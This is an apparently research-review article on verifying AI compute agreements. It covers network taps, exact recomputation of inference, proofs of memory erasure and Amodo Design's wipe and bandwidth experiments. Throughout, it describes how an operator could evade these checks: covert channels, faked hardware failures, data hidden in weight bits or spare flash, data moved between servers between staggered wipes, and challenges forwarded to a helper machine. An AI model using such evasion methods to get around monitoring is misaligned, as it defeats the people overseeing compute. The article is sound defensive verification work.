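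The remaining approach is a zero-knowledge proof, which needs no shared enclosure but takes much more computing. Cankaya cites zkLLM, which took 803 seconds on one Nvidia A100 chip to prove a single pass over 2,048 tokens through a model with 13 billion parameters. At that speed, 3,000 random checks would take 28 days of one chip's time, which a data centre could easily spare. However, such proofs work with integers and do not directly reproduce the rounding of the original run, so a verifier would still have to accept small mismatches.

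### Making the rounding reproducible

The slack would almost disappear if the verifier could reproduce the operator's rounding exactly. Cankaya argues in *Bit-Exact AI Inference Verification Without Performance Tradeoffs* that this is easier than it sounds. Two widely used programs for running language models, vLLM and Hugging Face's transformers, gave identical results under identical conditions, without the special settings that slow a chip down. The exception is code in which parallel calculations add to the same number in whatever order they finish.

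The operator would have to record the type of chip, the exact weights, the software versions, how it divided the model among chips, and the batch size, which is the number of requests a chip processes together. Only the batch size changes from moment to moment. Cankaya has written software that uses such records to imitate, on other hardware, the order in which a chip adds numbers, and has demonstrated it with the small model Qwen3 4B. The software is a proof of concept and has not been optimised for speed.

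Exact recomputation could also reveal some hidden work directly. An operator might use the spare arithmetic capacity discussed earlier to add an undeclared request to a batch of declared ones. The declared answers would still be right, but the larger batch could change their last digits, and a replay with the declared batch size would then not match. Checking that the declared work was done correctly therefore gives some evidence about whether all the work was declared. Integer arithmetic would remove this evidence too.

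Even if replay were perfect, the verifier could miss altered tokens that it did not sample. The example fleet sends up to 2 million tokens a second. If the operator replaced 0.1% of them with arbitrary data, at 17.2 bits per token, it could send 34 kilobits a second. About 3,000 random checks would catch this with 95% probability. Catching a leak of 1 kilobit a second with the same probability would take about 100,000 checks. Far fewer checks might deter a state that fears exposure.

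### Paths around the taps

All this assumes that the data leave through the monitored links. A covert channel can use any physical effect that the machines can vary and someone outside can measure, including radio waves, sound, heat and the current in power lines. Cankaya expects radio and power lines to have the most capacity.

The verifier can weaken these signals with enclosures and filters, or mask them with noise. The test is how clearly an accomplice could still receive the signal from somewhere the verifier's sensors would miss them. Governments already build shielded rooms for secret work, but those aim for almost no leakage, and workers assemble and test much of the equipment by hand. To meet Cankaya's looser target of less than kilobits per second, a large data centre needs cheaper equipment that factories can mass-produce.

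Operators can also send signals by withholding answers. Data centre hardware occasionally fails, so an operator could fake a failure to cut off an answer at a chosen point. Cankaya and colleagues estimate that, at normal failure rates, this would convey about 1 kilobit a day from a cluster of 200,000 accelerators. More frequent failures would show up in the records.

No one has tested these estimates against a serious attack. Cankaya lists as an open question whether a team of testers could run undeclared work on monitored hardware and get the results out.

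### A budget for escaped bits

The limits combine into one inequality:

escaped bits ≤ unexplained rate × time + residue

The unexplained rate is the most information that can leave unnoticed each second through outgoing traffic and covert channels combined. Residue counts as escaped because it survives the wipe, even if it never leaves the building.

A model with a trillion parameters at 16 bits each takes up 1.6 × 10¹³ bits. The table shows how long it would take to transfer this model and some smaller results at three rates. The middle rate is the worst case for the example fleet when recomputation is inexact.

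| Result | Size in bits | At 1 kbit/s | At 200 kbit/s | At 1 Mbit/s |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A page of text (3,000 characters) | 2.4 × 10⁴ | 24 seconds | 0.1 seconds | 0.02 seconds |
| A 100-megabyte update to a model | 8 × 10⁸ | 9 days | 67 minutes | 13 minutes |
| A trillion parameters at 4 bits each | 4 × 10¹² | 127 years | 231 days | 46 days |
| A trillion parameters at 16 bits each | 1.6 × 10¹³ | about 500 years | 2.5 years | 185 days |

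At 1 kilobit a second, stealing or smuggling out a large model would take too long to be practical, even with its weights rounded to 4 bits. At 1 megabit a second, it would take months. But if an accomplice outside already has the approved model, the operator may only need to send an update produced by the hidden training, and developers can often make such updates small.

Residue needs no time to build up. If each of 2,000 server trays had 1 gibibyte (GiB, about 1.07 gigabytes) that a wipe could not reach, the trays could together hold 1.7 × 10¹³ bits, slightly more than the trillion-parameter model. The verifier therefore has to set the limit for the whole site instead of for each machine, where a gibibyte may look negligible beside terabytes of storage. It must also control who removes hardware, since a tray that leaves for repair takes its residue with it.

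Wipes also interrupt hidden training. To resume, the job needs its latest weights and usually some running averages that take up more space than the weights. Anything that doesn't fit in the residue has to leave the building before the wipe and come back in afterwards. The operator can hide incoming data in prompts fairly freely, so the bottleneck is getting data out. With weekly wipes and a leak of 1 kilobit a second, the job could save at most 76 megabytes this way between wipes.

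### Small results and results used inside

The budget works well against a hidden job whose valuable output is a large file, but many valuable results are small. A plan for a cyberattack might fill a few pages. An operator that secretly tried 1,000 ways of training a model could use just ten bits to report which worked best. It could then use that method in a declared run, which would pass every check because recomputation doesn't test how the method was chosen.

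No realistic limit on leakage would stop ten bits from getting out. Cankaya and colleagues acknowledge this, and describe the remaining risk as covert work inside the data centre combined with very low-bandwidth signals about the results. They would counter it with separate evidence of how busy the chips were. They also suggest that after enough successful challenges, the verifier can be confident that the chips had no time left for hidden work. This argument relies on compute accounting, so it is again subject to uncertainty about how efficiently the declared jobs ran.

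A hidden job's results may never need to cross the monitored links. For example, the job could write training data for a declared model in the same building, and the declared training run would still be reproducible. To catch this, the verifier would have to trace every input of a declared job back to data the taps recorded coming in or to another declared job. The operator could still claim that the data came from a job that used less compute than the real one, but recomputing the claimed job should then fail to reproduce the data.

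### Traffic that is hard to reproduce

A chatbot's answers are easy to account for because the prompt, model and seed determine them almost completely. But a real data centre's links also carry administrators' commands, error logs, file transfers and sensor readings. Cankaya would like nearly all outgoing traffic to be explainable from what came in, but leaves open how feasible this is.

Nobody can recompute past chip temperatures. Cankaya and colleagues would limit how much of such data may leave, and the verifier can check compliance because the gateway hashes the data along with everything else. The limit would have to be tight. If each of 1,000 accelerators reported its temperature once a second and just one bit of each reading were unpredictable, those bits alone would total 1 kilobit a second.

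Training is even harder to verify than inference. When a declared training run ends, the operator will usually want to move the finished weights to other sites. If the verifier can reproduce the weights only approximately, the operator may be able to hide other data in the last bit of each one. For a trillion-parameter model, that is 10¹² bits, or 125 gigabytes, in a single legitimate transfer. This is one reason to start with inference, where the outputs are small and replay is closer to exact.

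Training also makes the boundary harder to monitor. Cankaya would either draw it around the whole cluster used for a training run or tap the internal networks, where traffic is so heavy that the verifier could probably record only random samples. If a run spans several data centres, the links between them carry huge volumes of gradients. The verifier could check that whatever leaves one monitored site arrives unchanged at another, so that nothing goes to a third place. But the verifier still wouldn't know what the gradients contain, and a hidden job could use the same links to coordinate across the sites. One of the six papers in MIRI's *Summary* (2026) of its work for an ICML workshop is about how far distributed training threatens the governance of computing.

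*Verifiable constraints on frontier training via proofs of compartmentalization* argues that inference naturally divides into groups of machines that can work in isolation, while frontier training cannot be divided this way because it requires heavy communication between machines. It proposes protocols for verifying that a data centre's work is so divided, without revealing confidential information. If the protocols work, the verifier could rule out hidden frontier training even when no result ever leaves the building. As with bandwidth limits, a hidden job that fits inside one group would still go undetected.

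## Protocols that prove memory has been erased

The budget for escaped bits holds only if a wipe has destroyed whatever a hidden job left in memory. The verifier can't look inside the chips to check this, so it has to query the machine, but the operator controls the machine's software.

A delete command would prove little even on an honest machine, because it usually removes a file's entry from an index and leaves the contents in place until the space is reused. If the operator instead agrees to overwrite everything with zeros and the verifier queries a million locations, a machine that always returns zero will pass, whatever it has stored. The same is true of any pattern that a short program can generate, because the operator can keep the program and use the rest of the memory for anything else.

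Random data allow no such shortcut, because nothing shorter than the data themselves can reproduce them. Suppose the memory holds n bits. The verifier sends n random bits and later asks for all of them back, but the machine has kept y bits for something hidden. The remaining n − y bits can be in 2^(n−y) different states, and each state leads to one answer. The machine can therefore return at most 2^(n−y) of the 2^n strings that the verifier might have sent, so its chance of passing is at most

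2^(n−y) ÷ 2^n = 2^(−y)

An operator that hides 100 bits, about a dozen characters of text, has less than one chance in 10³⁰ of passing, even with a faster processor.

### From a full stream to a short seed

*Secure Code Update for Embedded Devices via Proofs of Secure Erasure* (Perito and Tsudik, 2010) introduced the first proof of secure erasure, designed for cheap devices such as industrial sensors. The verifier fills the device's writable memory with random bits, the device sends them back, and the verifier then installs clean software. The protocol removes malware without having to detect it, because the random bits leave no room for it in memory.

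The proof requires a known amount of memory, unmodified hardware, a small read-only program that writes and reads the memory, and no outside help while the protocol runs. Perito and Tsudik had in mind an honest owner whose device was infected with a virus. A data centre operator, however, owns the hardware and could install memory that the verifier doesn't know about. No protocol of this kind would detect the extra memory, so inspectors have to establish how much each machine contains.

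Perito and Tsudik called it "woefully inefficient" to send the whole fill in both directions. They shortened the reply to a checksum, which made the protocol rely on cryptographic assumptions, and left shortening the outgoing stream to later work. Sending that stream is slow for AI servers too. In *Memory Wipes*, an account of experiments at the engineering company Amodo Design, samdorey estimates that sending 500 terabytes to a rack over an ordinary 400-gigabit link would take two to three hours.

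If the verifier sends a short seed s and has the machine fill each memory location i with the hash H(s, i), a cheating machine needs to keep only the seed, since it can compute any location's value on request with one hash. Perito and Tsudik raised this objection to an earlier scheme that filled memory from a seed. Chaining the locations, so that each holds the hash of the one before, hardly helps, because the machine can keep every second value and rebuild any missing one with a single hash. A secure scheme must fill memory with data that is slow to rebuild even for a machine that has kept most of it.

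Later designs solved only part of the problem. A 2011 scheme by Dziembowski, Kazana and Wichs assumed that part of a secret key stayed out of the attacker's reach. The proof for Karvelas and Kiayias's 2014 scheme covers only 1/32 of the memory. *Secure Memory Erasure in the Presence of Man-in-the-Middle Attackers* (Trujillo-Rasua, 2019) added a time limit to each answer, but a cheating device could discard data that earlier questions had made irrelevant. *Software-Based Memory Erasure with relaxed isolation requirements* (2024), by Bursuc, Mauw and colleagues, including Trujillo-Rasua, identified this flaw and proved the security of three new protocols, one that streams the fill and two that compute it from a seed.

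### Filling memory from a graph

The computed fill comes from a directed acyclic graph, which is a set of nodes joined by one-way arrows, with no route that leads back to its start. If an arrow runs from p to n, then p is a parent of n. Each node has a label:

L(n) = H(n, L(p₁), …, L(pₖ))

Here H is a hash function that the verifier's seed selects, and p₁ to pₖ are the parents of n. A node without parents has the label H(n). The protocol works as follows.

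1. The two sides agree on a graph and mark m of its nodes, one for each memory location.
2. The verifier sends a fresh seed.
3. The machine computes the labels and stores those of the m marked nodes, which fills its memory.
4. The verifier picks a marked node at random and starts a clock. The machine has to return the label before a deadline.
5. The verifier repeats this r times with new random choices. It can work out the correct labels for itself beforehand.

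Consider an example small enough to work through by hand, a graph of eight nodes in which each node's parents are all the earlier nodes. The memory has four locations, for the labels of nodes 5 to 8. In place of a real hash function, we calculate each label by adding the node's number to its parents' labels, multiplying the sum by 7 (the seed) and keeping the last two digits.

| Node | Node number plus parents' labels | Multiplied by 7 | Label | Stored at the end? |
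|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 7 | 07 | no |
| 2 | 2 + 7 = 9 | 63 | 63 | no |
| 3 | 3 + 7 + 63 = 73 | 511 | 11 | no |
| 4 | 4 + 7 + 63 + 11 = 85 | 595 | 95 | no |
| 5 | 5 + 7 + 63 + 11 + 95 = 181 | 1,267 | 67 | yes |
| 6 | 6 + 7 + 63 + 11 + 95 + 67 = 249 | 1,743 | 43 | yes |
| 7 | 7 + 7 + 63 + 11 + 95 + 67 + 43 = 293 | 2,051 | 51 | yes |
| 8 | 8 + 7 + 63 + 11 + 95 + 67 + 43 + 51 = 345 | 2,415 | 15 | yes |

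An honest machine ends with 67, 43, 51 and 15 in memory. It discards the first four labels, which it needed only to compute these values.

Now suppose a cheat wants one of the four locations for hidden data, so it drops the label of node 6. If the verifier asks for node 5, 7 or 8, the cheat answers at once. If the verifier asks for node 6, the cheat still has L(5), but it must compute L(1), L(2), L(3) and L(4) again before it can compute L(6). That takes five hashes. If the deadline leaves time for only four, the cheat fails. (The toy arithmetic has shortcuts that a real hash function lacks, so assume that the cheat has to compute each label from its parents.)

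The cheater could try storing some intermediate labels instead, for example by keeping L(4), L(7) and L(8). It can then recompute L(5) in four hashes, just within the time limit, but L(6) still takes five, which is too slow. It still fails one question in four, so storing L(4) gains it nothing.

The number of hashes that a cheat can compute before the deadline is q. The number it needs to rebuild a missing label is at least γ, apart from labels like L(5) in the second attempt, which the cheat made cheap by storing something else. The protocol requires

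q < γ

In the example, q is 4 and γ is 5. If the deadline were slightly longer, q would be 5, and the cheat could answer every question while keeping its hidden data.

A graph is *depth-robust* if some labels still take a long series of steps to compute, whichever others a cheat has stored. In Bursuc and colleagues' definition, the stored labels are represented by removing a set R of nodes. For any R with fewer than m nodes, at least m − |R| of the marked nodes must still lie at the end of a path of γ or more remaining nodes. The toy graph meets this definition with m = 4 and γ = 5. If three nodes are removed, the remaining five form a single path, because each has an arrow to every later one, and the path ends at a marked node. A cheat has to compute the labels along such a path one after another, since each depends on the one before, so extra processors wouldn't reduce the number of steps.

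The toy graph would be useless in practice, though, because computing L(8) takes seven earlier labels at once and the memory has room for four. The machine would need extra working memory, called scratch space. It uses this space while filling the rest of its memory, so the wipe can't easily cover it, and a cheater could hide data there afterwards.

Bursuc and colleagues designed a graph that needs almost no scratch space, because the machine can overwrite old labels with new ones as it goes. The graph starts from a single node, and each larger version consists of two copies of the previous one with a connector between them. A connector is a network in which any group of inputs can reach any equally large group of outputs along paths that share no nodes. Further connectors lead into the parts of the second copy. A cheating machine that stores only a few labels can't cut all these paths, so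 long ones remain.

This robustness requires a lot of hashing. For a memory of 2^k locations, the machine computes about 2(k² + k + 3) labels for each one it keeps, or about 550 with 65,536 locations (k = 16). Bursuc and colleagues' third protocol needs fewer hashes because it splits the memory into groups of 16 locations, with a small graph for each. It needs about 46 hashes per location regardless of memory size, but γ is only 16, so the deadline must be too short to compute 16 hashes.

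Gil-Pons, Mauw and Trujillo-Rasua (2025), in *Empirical Evaluation of Memory-Erasure Protocols*, ran seven protocols on three small internet-connected devices. The protocols were feasible, although slow devices could take several seconds. None was best in every setting, so it isn't obvious in advance which will be fastest. Network speed mattered more than the researchers had expected from earlier work.

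### How many questions the verifier has to ask

The formula for random checks of an operator's records also applies here. If a cheating device lacks a fraction f of the labels and can't rebuild them in time, r random questions detect the cheating with probability 1 − (1 − f)ʳ.

The difficulty is that a cheat needn't store whole labels. It could compress them, cut them up or combine several in one location. Bursuc and colleagues prove that none of this helps much. If labels are w bits long and the cheat uses M bits of memory to answer, its chance of passing is at most about

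(M ÷ mw)ʳ + 2^(−w)

The fraction in brackets is the share of memory that the cheat uses for the fill, or 1 − f. With 256-bit labels, the last term is negligible. In Bursuc and colleagues' example, a device with 100 kilobytes of memory may contain 6 kilobytes of malware, and 112 questions bring its chance of passing below 1 in 1,000.

For a machine with 1 terabyte of memory, the formula gives these numbers:

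| Memory withheld | Share of the total | Questions for a 95% chance of detection | Questions for 99.9% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60 gigabytes | 6% | 49 | 112 |
| 10 gigabytes | 1% | 299 | 688 |
| 1 gigabyte | 0.1% | 2,995 | 6,905 |
| 1 megabyte | 0.0001% | about 3 million | about 7 million |

Random questions therefore work well for finding hidden model weights but poorly for finding small amounts of hidden text. Finding a 3-kilobyte page of text in the same terabyte would take about a billion questions, or nearly 12 days at a millisecond each. Asking for the entire fill back would catch even that page, but the machine would have to send a terabyte.

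### What the proof leaves open

The formula applies to what Bursuc and colleagues call a graph-restricted cheat. It can store anything it likes, but it never guesses. It calls the hash function only on the correct inputs for some label, and it never returns a wrong answer. They consider this restriction plausible. Without it, the proof has to replace w in the first term with a smaller number:

w₀ = w − log₂ m − log₂ q

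On a small device the difference is modest, though it already makes the bound useless in the 100-kilobyte example. The difference grows with memory size. A tebibyte (2⁴⁰ bytes) in 256-bit labels has 2³⁵ locations. If a cheat can compute 2¹⁵ hashes before the deadline, w₀ is 256 − 35 − 15 = 206, and the theorem guarantees nothing against a cheat that withholds less than 50/256 of the memory, or about a fifth. This is a gap in the proof, not a known way to cheat, and Bursuc and colleagues list closing it as future work. Longer labels would also narrow the gap, since 50 bits is only about 1.2% of a 4,096-bit label.

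The proof also treats the hash function as a random oracle, an ideal function whose output nobody can predict without computing it. A faster algorithm for the real function or a faster chip would increase q, so the verifier has to assume that the operator will use the fastest processor available, even if a slower one filled the memory.

The program that does the erasing has to stay in memory, along with any drivers it needs, which is one reason some data always survives a wipe. A successful test applies only to the moments when the machine answered. The operator can load new data a minute later, and the verifier relies on its network taps to detect the transfer.

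### Help from another machine

An operator could pass even a perfect test without erasing anything by having the machine forward each question to a helper that has stored the whole fill, then return the helper's answer as its own. Random data, depth-robust graphs and long labels do not prevent this. Perito and Tsudik ruled it out by assuming complete radio silence during the test, which in practice requires jamming or a shielded enclosure.

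Bursuc and colleagues need only a slow connection to the helper. They allow the helper unlimited memory and computing power, and let it rewrite the machine's whole memory between questions. It just can't receive a question and return the answer before the deadline. The helper's freedom between questions turns out not to matter, because each new question is random and the best preparation is the same every time. The deadline has to satisfy

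honest reply time < deadline < min(time to ask a helper, time to compute γ hashes)

The verifier can increase the last of these by choosing a graph with a larger γ. The time to ask a helper depends on distance and cabling. A helper a kilometre away adds more than 6 microseconds, the time light takes to get there and back.

A helper in the next rack is harder to exclude, because fetching data from a neighbouring server adds only 1 to 2 microseconds. The verifier would have to detect that delay through a network card whose own delays vary by tens to low hundreds of nanoseconds, even with carefully tuned software. Cankaya estimates that the extra delay would be about ten times as large as this variation, but this has not been demonstrated.

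The timing device would also have to sit close to the memory it tests. One device per server would be expensive, but every switch between the device and a server adds delays that could hide the timing difference. Cankaya therefore uses the term "response-time domains" for groups of memory locations that a given device can't tell apart by timing. If a domain contains several servers, the verifier can unplug the links between them or stop trying to distinguish them.

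### Why all the machines have to be wiped together

Suppose the verifier wipes server A on Monday and server B on Tuesday. The operator can keep its hidden data on B during Monday's test, copy it to A overnight, and pass both tests. The data survives even though each test was sound. The same trick works between two disks in one server, as samdorey points out, or between memory and disk.

The verifier can prevent this by filling all the memory at the same time and keeping it full until the last question. It then matters much less which server answers. If a group of servers can hold 100 terabytes and the verifier has given them 100 terabytes of fill, a server that stores its neighbour's labels has no room for its own. The verifier can therefore treat the group as one large machine, without having to tell neighbouring servers apart, as long as no helper outside the group can answer in time.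 Each server needs a different fill, however, because two servers with the same fill could share one copy and leave half their combined memory free.

The test then depends mostly on where the boundary of the group is drawn. Amodo's experiments base the deadline on an assumed round trip of 1 millisecond. That is too short to recompute a label but long enough to query a neighbouring device hundreds of times, so the neighbours' memory must be full as well. The boundary must also include less obvious places to store data, such as network switches, which have their own memory. How to wipe that memory is still an open question, according to samdorey.

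Wiping a whole group at once interrupts everything its customers are running. A verifier could wipe a few groups at a time, but only if the taps between groups would reveal any transfer from a group not yet wiped to one already wiped.

### Keeping memory full while a job runs

An erasure proof covers only the time when the chip's work is paused. A memory exhaustion protocol would run during a declared job, keeping the chip's memory so full that no other job could run alongside it. So far, such protocols have only been sketched.

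A chip that should be idle is the easiest to verify. The verifier fills its memory with data and then asks a series of questions that each depend on all of it. For example, it might ask for the sum of all the stored numbers, each multiplied by a fresh random weight that the chip generates from a short seed. A chip that has discarded much of the data must rebuild it before it can answer. If the verifier sends each question as soon as it receives the last answer, the chip has no time for other work.

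The timing matters because a program can compute even when memory is full. In catalytic computation, a program borrows memory that is full of someone else's data, works in it and then restores the original contents. It is unclear how useful this would be to a hidden job, but a test that checked only the contents would miss it.

The obvious definition of security is too strict for a protocol that runs on a chip with real work to do. It would require that an operator who computes anything except the declared job, at any point, be reported with at least some fixed probability. But a language model can't produce an answer without first computing the values in its middle layers, and those are the results of other computations, so under a literal reading even an honest operator would be in violation. A looser definition would have to distinguish the by-products of the declared job from the product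 of a hidden one, and nobody has a satisfactory way to define that distinction.

On a real server, the operator could also cheat by moving part of the fill to a disk and fetching it when needed, or by having the CPU answer the questions while the accelerator does something else. To prevent this, the questions would have to require more computation than the CPU could finish in time, with deadlines too short to fetch the data from disk. Large matrix multiplications might work, since accelerators do them much faster than CPUs, but it is unknown whether the margins are wide enough on a chip like the H100.

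Extending the protocol to any declared job would require program obfuscation, which turns a program into a form that still runs but reveals nothing about how it works. The job's data would look random to the operator, who couldn't compress them to free memory. General-purpose obfuscation is far too slow to run a language model, and the security of the combined scheme is a conjecture. If the aim is only to let two rival states use a fixed model on a fixed set of chips, it would be simpler for technicians from both to set up the servers together.

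## Laboratory tests of memory wiping and bandwidth limits

To prove that it has erased a machine's memory, a program needs control of all of that memory. Operating systems exist partly to prevent this, since a program that could write anywhere could crash the machine or take it over. When engineers at Amodo Design tested a wipe on real hardware in 2026, much of their work went into keeping the operating system from interfering.

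Linux gives each program a set of virtual addresses, which the processor translates into physical locations. If physical memory runs short, Linux moves some of the program's data to disk and fetches it back on demand. A wiping program could therefore write all its data and still leave parts of physical memory untouched. The file /dev/mem gives direct access to physical memory, but most versions of Linux disable it. samdorey reports that even with it enabled, Linux would pause the program, move its data or shut it down. So the engineers built the eraser into the kernel, the part of Linux that controls the hardware. Nothing there stops it from overwriting memory that the kernel needs, which crashes the machine.

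### A Raspberry Pi, almost wiped

The first machine was a Raspberry Pi 5, a cheap single-board computer, with 2 GB of memory and an attached solid-state drive. The engineers cut Linux down, removing even the display driver, to leave as little as possible unwiped. A simple version of the eraser then overwrote more than 1,900 MB of the 2 GB and the whole drive.

That leaves up to about 5% of the Pi's memory unwiped, which is a lot for a verifier who worries about fractions of a per cent. The share should be much smaller on a server, because the stripped-down system should take up roughly the same space however much memory the machine has. A residue of 100 MB is 5% of the Pi's memory but only 0.006% of the memory in a server with 1.7 TB. However, an AI server also needs GPU drivers, which the Pi did not, and these could add to the residue.

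### Why one large graph takes days

Amodo then tested a server with Nvidia H200 GPUs and a 32-core AMD processor. This time the machine filled its memory using the graph protocol, in which it computes labels from a seed. If it cheats by discarding a label, rebuilding that label takes at least γ hashes, more than the q hashes it can compute before the deadline.

The engineers benchmarked hash functions on short inputs, because each label is the hash of only a few others. They chose BLAKE3 for the GPU's memory and Dual-AES-PRF, which uses the AES encryption circuits built into ordinary processors, for host memory and disks. Using two functions also makes it harder for a cheater to rebuild host-memory labels on the GPU, or GPU-memory labels on the host.

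samdorey argues that the function need not be cryptographically strong, so long as nobody can get an output without doing the calculation. That is still a lot to ask of Dual-AES-PRF. Functions of this type look random to people who don't know the key, whereas a machine that computes its own fill has to have the key. No one has shown that a cheat could exploit this, but the security proof assumes an ideal hash function, and it isn't obvious that this one is a good stand-in.

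Filling 130 GiB of memory with 32-byte labels from a single graph would take about 61 hours at the measured rate of 40.9 million hashes a second. The memory holds about 4.4 billion labels, but the machine has to compute 9.1 trillion, or 2,084 for every one it keeps. The rest are intermediate labels, which serve only to make the final ones hard to rebuild. The number of intermediate labels per final label grows with roughly the square of the number of times the graph has doubled in size, and a graph this large takes 32 doublings.

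Most of that effort is wasted. In this construction, γ equals the number of labels the graph keeps, so a cheater would need more than 4 billion hashes in a row to rebuild one label. This would take nearly two minutes, but the deadline is one millisecond.

The remedy is to cut the memory into chunks and give each its own small graph. With a deadline of 1 millisecond, a cheat can compute

q = 40.9 million × 0.001 = 40,900 hashes

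and the smallest power of two above this is 65,536, which becomes γ. (The construction allows only powers of two.) Each graph then fills 2 MiB, and 130 GiB takes 66,560 graphs. With 16 doublings instead of 32, the formula from Bursuc and colleagues gives about 550 hashes for each label kept, roughly a quarter as many as before. The processor's threads can also work on different chunks at once. If 32 threads each kept up the measured rate, the 61 hours would shrink to about half an hour. Small graphs need less working space too, so the eraser can reach more of the memory.

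The margin between q and γ is thin, so a processor that computed this hash 1.6 times as fast could rebuild a missing label in time. The engineers consider the 1-millisecond round trip a safe overestimate, since memory and data-centre networks respond much faster. If a real network allowed a deadline of 0.1 milliseconds, q would fall to about 4,090, and the same graphs would be safe against a processor 16 times as fast.

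The verifier only has to compute the chunks that contain the labels it plans to ask for. Each chunk takes about 36 million hashes, or just under a second on one thread. About 3,000 requests for labels would probably expose a missing 0.1% of memory, and 32 threads could compute the chunks for those requests in less than a minute and a half.

Amodo's first published times were wrong because the calculation omitted part of the requirement that only hard-to-rebuild labels may fill the memory, and so left out much of the scaffolding. The figures here come from the corrected version. Using chunks and a γ of 32,768 for the GPU's memory, samdorey scales the corrected results up to one tray (a server shelf in a rack) of Nvidia's GB200 system and gets 43 minutes for all of the tray's volatile memory.

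### Disks are the slow part

The disk test used a 1 TB drive with an advertised write speed of 4,000 megabytes a second. The drive held that speed for about 12 GiB, then slowed to between 70 and 180 MiB a second, averaging 160. Many drives of this size set aside around 30 GB as a fast cache and slow down once it is full. Filling the drive took about an hour and 35 minutes.

At that rate, writing to all 15 TB of disk that samdorey assumes for a GB200 tray would take over 24 hours, assuming the machine writes to its drives one after another. NVIDIA's *Appendix B*, a specification for the newer GB300 tray, lists more storage, with eight 4 TB data drives and a 2 TB boot drive. At the test drive's speed, writing to these one after another would take 56 hours, while writing to them all at once would take 6.6 hours, the time needed for a single 4 TB drive.

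Nobody has tested parallel writing yet, and newer drives probably sustain their speed better. But each label on a disk requires hundreds of hashes, so the processor could become the bottleneck if the disks were faster. In that case, samdorey would move the hashing to the GPUs.

| Quantity | Figure | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Memory wiped on a Raspberry Pi 5 | over 1,900 MB of 2 GB | measured |
| Hash rate for host memory | 40.9 million a second | measured |
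| Round trip to the verifier | 1 millisecond | assumed |
| One graph for 130 GiB | 61 hours | calculated from the hash rate |
| Volatile memory of a GB200 tray | 43 minutes | scaled up from the H200 server |
| Filling one 1 TB disk | 1 hour 35 minutes | measured |
| All memory and disks of a GB200 tray | over 24 hours | scaled up from one disk |
| Memory that a wipe leaves | under 1 GiB | target |

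### What survives, and whether it matters

A memory wipe has to leave some data in place, including the reduced operating system, the GPU drivers and various cryptographic keys. samdorey thinks a minimal version of Linux should keep this data under 1 GiB in total, but nobody has yet shown this on a GPU server. Drives, network cards and other components store their firmware (built-in software) in small memories of their own, and network switches also have memory.

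Flash drives pose a larger problem. They contain more flash than the server can use, because the drive's controller needs spare blocks to replace worn ones. An eraser that writes through the normal interface can't reach the spare blocks, but an operator who rewrote the controller's firmware might be able to. If the spare flash came to 7% of the advertised capacity, a tray with 34 TB of disk would have 2.4 TB that the wipe missed, enough to hold a trillion-parameter model at 16 bits per parameter.

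*Can governments quickly and cheaply slow AI training?* calls memory wipes "Maybe impractical" because more than 99.99% of a rack's memory would have to be erased and outsiders can't be sure what the developer's hardware and firmware conceal. The percentage comes from a calculation, not a wiping experiment. A rack with 100 GPUs of 192 GB each has 19,200 GB of GPU memory, and a hidden model might fit in 1 GB, or 0.005% of it. A later note on the essay is more hopeful about developing verification measures at short notice, but it names only proof of memory and recomputation as probably workable and doesn't mention wipes.

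Amodo's target would miss the essay's standard. At four GPUs to a tray, as in the GB300, 100 GPUs occupy 25 trays. If each tray kept 1 GiB, the operator would have about 27 GB, enough for 27 models of 1 GB each. Drivers would take up some of that space, but the verifier couldn't tell how much. Whether this is a failure depends on what the agreement forbids. At 16 bits per parameter, a 13-billion-parameter model would fit in 27 GB, but a trillion-parameter model would need 2,000 GB.

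It would be simpler to keep disks out of the machines that need wiping. Inference servers would have only volatile memory and would load approved models over the network from a separate bank of disks. The estimated wipe time would then fall from a day to 43 minutes, and the spare flash would no longer be inside the servers. Cutting the power might be even quicker, since volatile memory soon loses its contents without it. However, firmware would survive, and the verifier would have to make sure that no component had a battery.

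This moves part of the problem to the disk bank, because an operator who hid a model there could reload it after each wipe. The verifier therefore has to check what leaves the bank against a list of approved models, which it can do with hashes. samdorey does not specify what a data centre with separate storage would look like or how anyone would wipe the storage. The argument for the layout is sound, but it relies on an extrapolated figure of 43 minutes, and no one has wiped a full rack with either layout.

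### How much traffic training and inference produce

Wiping memory does little good if the hidden data can come straight back over the network. Bandwidth limits address this. Scher and Thiergart proposed a cap that lets text through but blocks gradients, and *De-risking Interconnect Limits for AI Verification* (Sarbakysh and Moskvin, 2026) reports a small trial of the idea, supervised by MIRI's Aaron Scher.

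The tests used two servers with two Nvidia A100 GPUs each, connected by an ordinary 100-gigabit Ethernet link. Software on both servers reported traffic every 15 seconds. The training workloads were Llama 3.1 8B and a smaller mixture-of-experts model, each split across the four GPUs. The inference workloads were Llama 2 70B, which ran on text, and two other models that generate images and short videos.

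Training sent an average of 2 to 3 gigabytes a second between the servers, while text inference sent roughly 10 kilobytes a second. The set-up explains part of this gap. The text model ran on a single server and only needed to send prompts and answers, whereas the training runs had to share their work across the link at every step. Commercial services often spread one model over dozens of GPUs, and the bandwidth cap would then have to apply to traffic in and out of the whole group.

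Sarbakysh and Moskvin estimate the bandwidth needs of larger systems by calculation. Training a model the size of DeepSeek-R1, with 671 billion parameters, would need on the order of 100 gigabytes a second per node. A 72-GPU node answering prompts with that model would need about 1.4 megabytes a second, assuming 10,000 tokens per GPU per second and two bytes per token.

They propose a limit of 1 megabyte a second for their own cluster. *Can governments quickly and cheaply slow AI training?* suggests 100 kilobytes a second for a whole rack, because Google's 480 trillion tokens a month, spread over the equivalent of 30,000 racks, come to about 20 kilobytes a second per rack. The limits differ mainly because the first is based on a busy node and the second on a company-wide average. A rack running at the busy node's rate would need 14 times the bandwidth that the 100-kilobyte limit allows.

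Image generation strains the looser limit. One request every two seconds produced peaks of 700 kilobytes a second, so a server handling ten times as many requests would need about 7 megabytes a second. Video used less bandwidth because each clip took the GPUs so long to generate. An operator who sells image generation would need a higher cap, which would also let through more of a hidden job's data.

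### What a cap would do to a training run

The experiment measured traffic on an uncapped link. It didn't measure how much a cap would slow each job, but the traffic volumes allow an estimate. The ordinary training run moved over 10 TB between the servers. Sarbakysh and Moskvin then repeated it with DiLoCo, a training method in which each server works alone for many steps (here 500) before exchanging the accumulated changes. This cut the total to about 100 GB.

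| Job | Data over the link | Time at 2 GB a second | Time at 1 MB a second |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training run | 10 TB | 83 minutes | 116 days |
| The same run with DiLoCo | 100 GB | 50 seconds | 28 hours |
| DiLoCo with changes compressed 100 times | 1 GB | half a second | 17 minutes |
| Loading Llama 2 70B at 16 bits | 140 GB | 70 seconds | 39 hours |

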